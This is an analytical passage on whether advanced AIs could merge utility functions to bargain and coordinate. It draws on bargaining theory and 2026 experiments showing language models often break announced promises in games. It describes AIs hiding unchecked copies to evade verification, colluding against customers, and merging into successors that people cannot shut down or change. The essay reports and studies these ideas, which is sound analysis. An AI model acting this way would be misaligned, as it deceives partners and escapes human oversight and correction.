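Owners can also gain by misreporting their beliefs. Suppose Alice is really only 60% sure of red, Bob is 90% sure of green, and their starting weights are equal.

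| Alice's reported probability of red | If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | Whole cake to Alice | Whole cake to Bob | 18 | 27 |
| 50% | Whole cake to Alice | Split | 26 | 18 |

Alice can claim to be less sure than she is that the cake is red. She then keeps more weight if it is green, just enough for the robot to split it. If she reports her beliefs honestly, she gets 18, less than the 20 she would get from an even split, so she might refuse to share the robot. Critch lists both problems as open. The owners need a way to get each other to report their beliefs honestly, and starting weights that leave each of them at least as well off as without an agreement.

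If owners keep their evidence to themselves, averaging their beliefs can also give a badly wrong answer. Mongin gives an example with an urn in which 10% of the balls are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then estimates the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew a white ball says 10%, because the number is even only if the other person drew a white ball too. If both people say 10%, the ordinary and geometric averages are also 10%. But an observer who knows the set-up can infer from these estimates that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even. The two people would draw the same conclusion if they heard each other's estimates.

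The owners can still disagree after sharing everything, as did the two agents with opposite theories about a sensor's wiring. *Two perspectives on consensus for (Bayesian) inference and decisions* gives conditions under which growing evidence makes people almost certain of the truth and brings their probabilities together. But a group may have to decide long before it has that much evidence.

Even if the owners' beliefs converge, Critch and Russell's machine does not return to its starting weights. Suppose it also has to divide a second cake, and the owners agree on what colour it will be. If the first cake was red, Alice still has nine times Bob's weight, so she also gets all of the second cake. Bob accepted this plan when he expected to win. Now that he and Alice agree about everything, he has a strong reason to demand new weights, and the original plan works only if he cannot get them.

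## The proposal that advanced AIs merge their utility functions

Bob's demand for new weights is an example of a general problem. A joint plan lasts only as long as nobody can gain by leaving it. In 2019 the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that advanced AIs could deal with this problem much more easily than people can. Two AIs could replace their utility functions with the same compromise function, and each could verify that the other had done so. Or they could jointly build a successor with the compromise function and give it their resources. Dai considered the two methods equivalent and said that people can do neither.

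### Why a promise is not enough

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, gave language models a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The total payoff is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one defects and 2 if both defect. Two agents can work this out and promise to cooperate. But each earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so if nothing enforces the promise, both defect and get 1 each. Sharing more information would not help, because they already know everything about the game.

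A merged agent that controls both moves and maximises the sum of the two utilities chooses the outcome worth 4, and no separate agent remains that could gain by defecting.

### From disclosure to the transfer of control

A merger would take five steps.

1. The AIs disclose what they value, what they know and what each could achieve alone.
2. They bargain over the weights in the compromise function. If their beliefs differ, they also have to decide whether the weights should shift with the evidence.
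3. They build the successor, or rewrite themselves.
4. They verify that the successor maximises the agreed function and contains no hidden instruction to favour one of them.
5. They transfer control of their money, computers and other resources.

The transfer can itself be a prisoner's dilemma. If both AIs hand over their resources, each might get 2. If only agent 2 does, agent 1 might get 3 and agent 2 nothing, because agent 1 keeps its own resources and also benefits from a successor that gives weight to its goals. Handing over the resources in small instalments limits what either AI can gain by stopping, but the one that makes the last transfer gets nothing more in return for it.

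Software can also copy itself. An AI could hand over everything it is known to own and leave a copy with the old utility function on a computer that nobody checks. Inspecting the successor would not reveal the copy. A commenter on Dai's argument suggested that AIs might therefore find coordination harder than people do, since people have bodies, which make them harder to hide and easier to punish.

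### Whether anyone can read an AI's values

The same commenter doubted that AIs would have explicit utility functions to merge, since a neural network's values may lie somewhere in its billions of parameters, in a form that nobody can write down. Dai replied that the AIs would only have to isolate the part of each network that evaluates outcomes. Their successor could then maximise a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. That part may be too entangled with the rest of the network to isolate, but Dai saw no reason why AIs with separable values could not be nearly as intelligent as those with entangled values. In that case, Dai argued, the AIs with separable values would outcompete the others because they could merge.

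This reply assumes that an AI loses little by having separable values and that it benefits from cooperating. Another commenter questioned the second assumption, because evolution also favors organisms that accept help and give none. Dai answered that he meant cooperation with some mechanism that makes it mutual. But a merger has such a mechanism only if the AIs can verify each other's values, so AIs with unreadable values cannot start cooperating by merging. At best, the argument from competition helps predict which AIs might prevail in the long run, but it gives no reason to expect that the first powerful AIs could merge.

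*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, an online discussion from 2023, began with a similar doubt. The person who opened it compared AIs reading each other's source code to people coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. One AI could run a copy of another to see how it behaves, but safely containing the copy should be as hard for AIs as for people. One reply was that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate and build a successor with compromise values, somewhat like two parents raising a child. Another was that AIs that improve themselves will probably end up with explicit values, because explicit values protect them against manipulation and gradual change.

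Reading an AI's code proves little if the AI can show one program and run another. Building a successor together solves part of this problem, because both AIs can watch the construction and inspect the same program. Neither has to trust the other's code at that stage, but each still has to trust what the other said about its values when they set the terms of the merger.

### Misstated values

The first owner's agent in the convoy could also get its way in a merger by overstating the value of the bridge. The AIs would then build a successor that counts the bridge as worth 12 to the first owner instead of 10. The second owner's agent could verify that the successor matches the agreement, but this would not show whether the reports behind the agreement were true.

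An AI can also gain by exaggerating what it could do without a deal. Suppose one of two AIs has a button that would destroy half of what the other values. A participant in a related discussion expected the merged AI to give more weight to the goals of the one with the button. Someone objected that this would start an arms race, with AIs investing in such buttons before they negotiate. The reply was that rational AIs would predict the outcome of the race and bargain on that basis instead of running it. That works only if each AI knows what the other could build, but both have reason to overstate what they could build.

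Another commenter pointed out that Dai's proposal is equivalent to Coasean efficiency in economics. Parties that can bargain freely and enforce their deals should reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, which normally maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Saying that AIs will adopt a compromise function therefore just means that they will bargain efficiently. This leaves unexplained how they would overcome the usual obstacles, such as hidden information and unenforceable promises.

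Dai answered that most coordination failures among people come from deals they cannot enforce, such as an agreement among a company's employees to stop shirking. If so, easy verification would prevent most of these failures even if bargaining stayed difficult. Others thought bargaining itself was often the obstacle, as when two children fight over a toy.

### Why rational agents fail to reach a deal

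Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys things they could have shared. In his example, two sides have to divide $100. They can also fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, if side 1 would win with probability $p$ and fighting costs the two sides $c_1$ and $c_2$ (as shares of the prize), both prefer a deal in which side 1's share $x$ satisfies

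$$p - c_1 < x < p + c_2.$$

The formula assumes that they care only about average amounts. If they dislike risk, the range is wider still.

Fearon considers two explanations convincing. One is that a side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. If both sides put their own chance of winning above 70%, each expects more than $50 from fighting, and no split satisfies both. Rational agents with the same evidence should not disagree like this, so at least one must know something that the other does not. A side that knows it is strong could say so, but its opponent would have little reason to believe it. An opponent who believed it had a 90% chance of losing would expect to lose $10 by fighting and would settle for almost nothing, so a weak side would also gain from claiming to be strong.

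The other explanation is that the sides cannot commit to a deal. Suppose side 2 will be stronger next year and would then win 90% of the time. Whatever they agree now, side 2 could demand the whole $100 next year, because side 1 would lose $10 on average by resisting. Side 1 is better off fighting now, while fighting is worth $30, even though a lasting even split would give each side $50. Fearon argues that preventive wars come from this inability to commit rather than from the change in power alone.

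He is less convinced by a third explanation, that some things cannot be divided. States can pay each other or draw lots, as Mafia families have reportedly done for construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. An example from the discussion of Dai's proposal helps to explain why. In a war, country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, at a cost of $1 trillion to each. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead, with A winning on nine of the ten sides. But if A loses the roll, it can still attack, so B's chance of being conquered rises from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. B has no reason to agree to the roll unless something binds A to the result.

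A completed merger would solve the commitment problem, because neither AI would keep any separate power to reopen the deal. It would not solve the problem of private information, which arises earlier, when the AIs bargain over the weights. Suppose agent 1 has a secret weapon and wants a larger weight for it. If it explains the weapon, agent 2 can prepare a defence. One proposed remedy is for agent 2 to commit in advance to concede more if an inspection confirms the weapon. But agent 2 can prove that commitment only by opening its own code, which reveals its own secrets, and just hearing that a weapon exists may help agent 2 prepare. A neutral inspector could keep both agents' secrets, but only if it controlled enough of their resources to stop them from cheating. The agents would therefore need something close to a merged AI before they could negotiate the merger.

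Stefan Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021) that bargaining between AIs could fail catastrophically even if they are faithful to their owners, and that we cannot safely leave this problem to the AIs. He thinks developers are better placed to solve it, which fits the earlier proposal that owners agree on a welfare function before deployment.

### Similar minds

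The 2023 discussion also considered whether AIs would cooperate because they are alike. The person who opened it doubted that similar training could be the reason, because people are even more alike and still fight. Several replies relied on closer similarity, since most powerful AIs might be near-copies of one system if AI progress were very fast. An agent that is certain its opponent will choose as it does compares only the payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation with the payoff of 1 for mutual defection, so it cooperates. Decision theories that recommend this reasoning would let copies cooperate without merging.

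The argument is much weaker for agents that are only similar. If agent 1 thinks that agent 2 will match its choice with probability $q$, whether that choice is to cooperate or to defect, then cooperating is worth $2q$ and defecting is worth $q + 3(1-q) = 3 - 2q$. Cooperating is better only if $q$ is above 3/4. To be that confident, agent 1 has to know a lot about how agent 2 reasons. One participant imagined billions of digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann deciding whether to take power. The person who opened the discussion expected most of the copies to side with whichever group of people they worked for, since cooperation is not trivial even with a near-copy.

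### Whether language models keep their word

Current language models cannot merge, but researchers have tested whether they keep to their agreements and announcements. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-round games. The researchers told each model what it and the others had publicly announced, then let it choose its actual move in private. On average, the models departed from the announcement 56.6% of the time. They did so 38.4% of the time when they could gain at the group's expense, and 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group. In most cases, the models' written reasoning showed little awareness that they were breaking a promise. That may be because the experimenters had chosen the announcements for them.

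In a second experiment, reported in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five AI agents played games for ten rounds. In each round, the agents wrote a private plan, announced a move and then acted. How often they broke from the move they had announced depended heavily on the game.

| Model | Lowest share of broken announcements | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
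| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

Claude kept its word every time in a game where the reward depends on the smallest effort anyone makes, so a player gains little by lying about their effort. GPT-5.2's highest share came from a restaurant game in which five diners split the bill equally. Each earns 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one, but an individual diner always earns more by ordering the expensive meal.

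*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) uses a stricter definition of a broken agreement, under which an agent may change its mind, for example in response to news, if it says so before it acts. Most of the broken announcements in the restaurant game would still count as broken under this definition, because in over 90% of those by GPT-5.2 and Llama, the break already appeared in the private plans. An agent may also break a promise without meaning to. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that depend on abilities the model lacks, such as a promise to follow up tomorrow when it has no way to do so.

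Mixed groups had more trouble in the restaurant game. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round, while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned only 0.02. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced that they would, but the others then ordered the expensive one. Claude and GPT-5.2 did not exploit each other. At first they promised the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, but by the fourth round they truthfully announced the expensive one. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale. They still earned 2 each when they could have earned 3, so honest announcements alone did not lead them to the best joint plan.

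Enforcement made a much larger difference. Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points in four games with the same kind of conflict as the prisoner's dilemma, and added arrangements that could support cooperation. In the table, 0% means the agents did no better than if everyone defected, and 100% means they did as well as if everyone cooperated.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
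|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners, with their records and those of their past partners | 23% |
| New partners, with their own records only | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that can act for the agents | 70% |
| Contracts with payments | 80% |

The mediator comes closest to a merged agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can announce that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate to it, and defect for an agent if only that agent delegates. If agent 2 delegates, agent 1 gets a payoff of 2 by delegating too and at most 1 otherwise. If agent 2 does not delegate, delegating gives agent 1 the same result as defecting. So delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other agent also delegates. A contract can work by requiring anyone who defects to pay 2 to the other agent. Cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever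 the other agent does.

Each model had to design and propose a mediator or a contract, and a vote selected one. In the prisoner's dilemma and a game about trust, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators gave the agents good reason to delegate if the others did. Even so, the older GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often did not delegate. Repeated play, mediators and contracts each achieved at least 99% of the possible gain when Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models earned more.

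These results support the bargaining and design steps of Dai's proposal, at least in small games. But the agents knew all the payoffs, so they never had to find out what the others valued. The experimenters' software carried out the mediator's plan and collected the payments, so the agents never had to verify that the mediator was honest or give up resources they could have kept.

The instruction to maximise one's own points may also partly explain the low figure of 7%. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that some models cooperated far more than people do in the prisoner's dilemma and others never did. None of its twelve models had a cooperation rate within the human range of 20% to 50%.

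### Whose utility counts

A merger maximises its members' utilities, so it can be best for them and still harm everyone else. Suppose two AIs sell the same service, which costs nothing to provide, and customers buy $10 - p$ units at price $p$.

| | Price | AIs' profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AIs compete | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| The AIs merge | 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |

Competition between the two AIs drives the price down to cost. If they merge, they charge 5, which maximises their profit, $p(10-p)$. Together the two AIs gain 25, and their customers lose 37.5.

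*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) discusses such cases under the heading of exclusion and collusion. Greater skill at cooperation helps anyone who cooperates, including criminals, bidders who rig an auction and firms that fix prices, so societies forbid some kinds of cooperation. The ability to make binding commitments makes both promises and threats more credible.

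Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless suggest that large and widely shared improvements in cooperation tend to make people better off overall. They argue that cooperation directly benefits those who cooperate, while the harm to others is a side effect, and that gains in the ability to coerce partly cancel out when everyone has them. Neither argument is very reassuring if only a few powerful AIs can merge.

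The economist Robin Hanson suggested that people could rely on AIs to respect their property if both lived under the same laws, which the AIs would need to keep the peace among themselves. Dai replied that AIs that can merge would not need laws for that purpose, so people could not count on being protected by them. AIs might be dangerous to others even if they fought among themselves. A participant in the 2023 discussion noted that the Spanish conquistadors fought one another while they conquered the Americas.

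An AI's owner can be an outsider too, if the AI puts something other than the owner's wishes into the compromise function. One safeguard is to let people shut the AI down or change it. Dai pointed out that such an AI seemingly could not merge with one that people cannot change, because people would either be able to change the successor or not. If merging brings a large advantage, AIs with this safeguard would be at a disadvantage.

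Outsiders who can neither offer the merging AIs anything nor threaten them also have little influence over the weights. The compromise function includes their welfare only if at least one of the AIs already values it, and then only with whatever weight that AI can negotiate for its goals.
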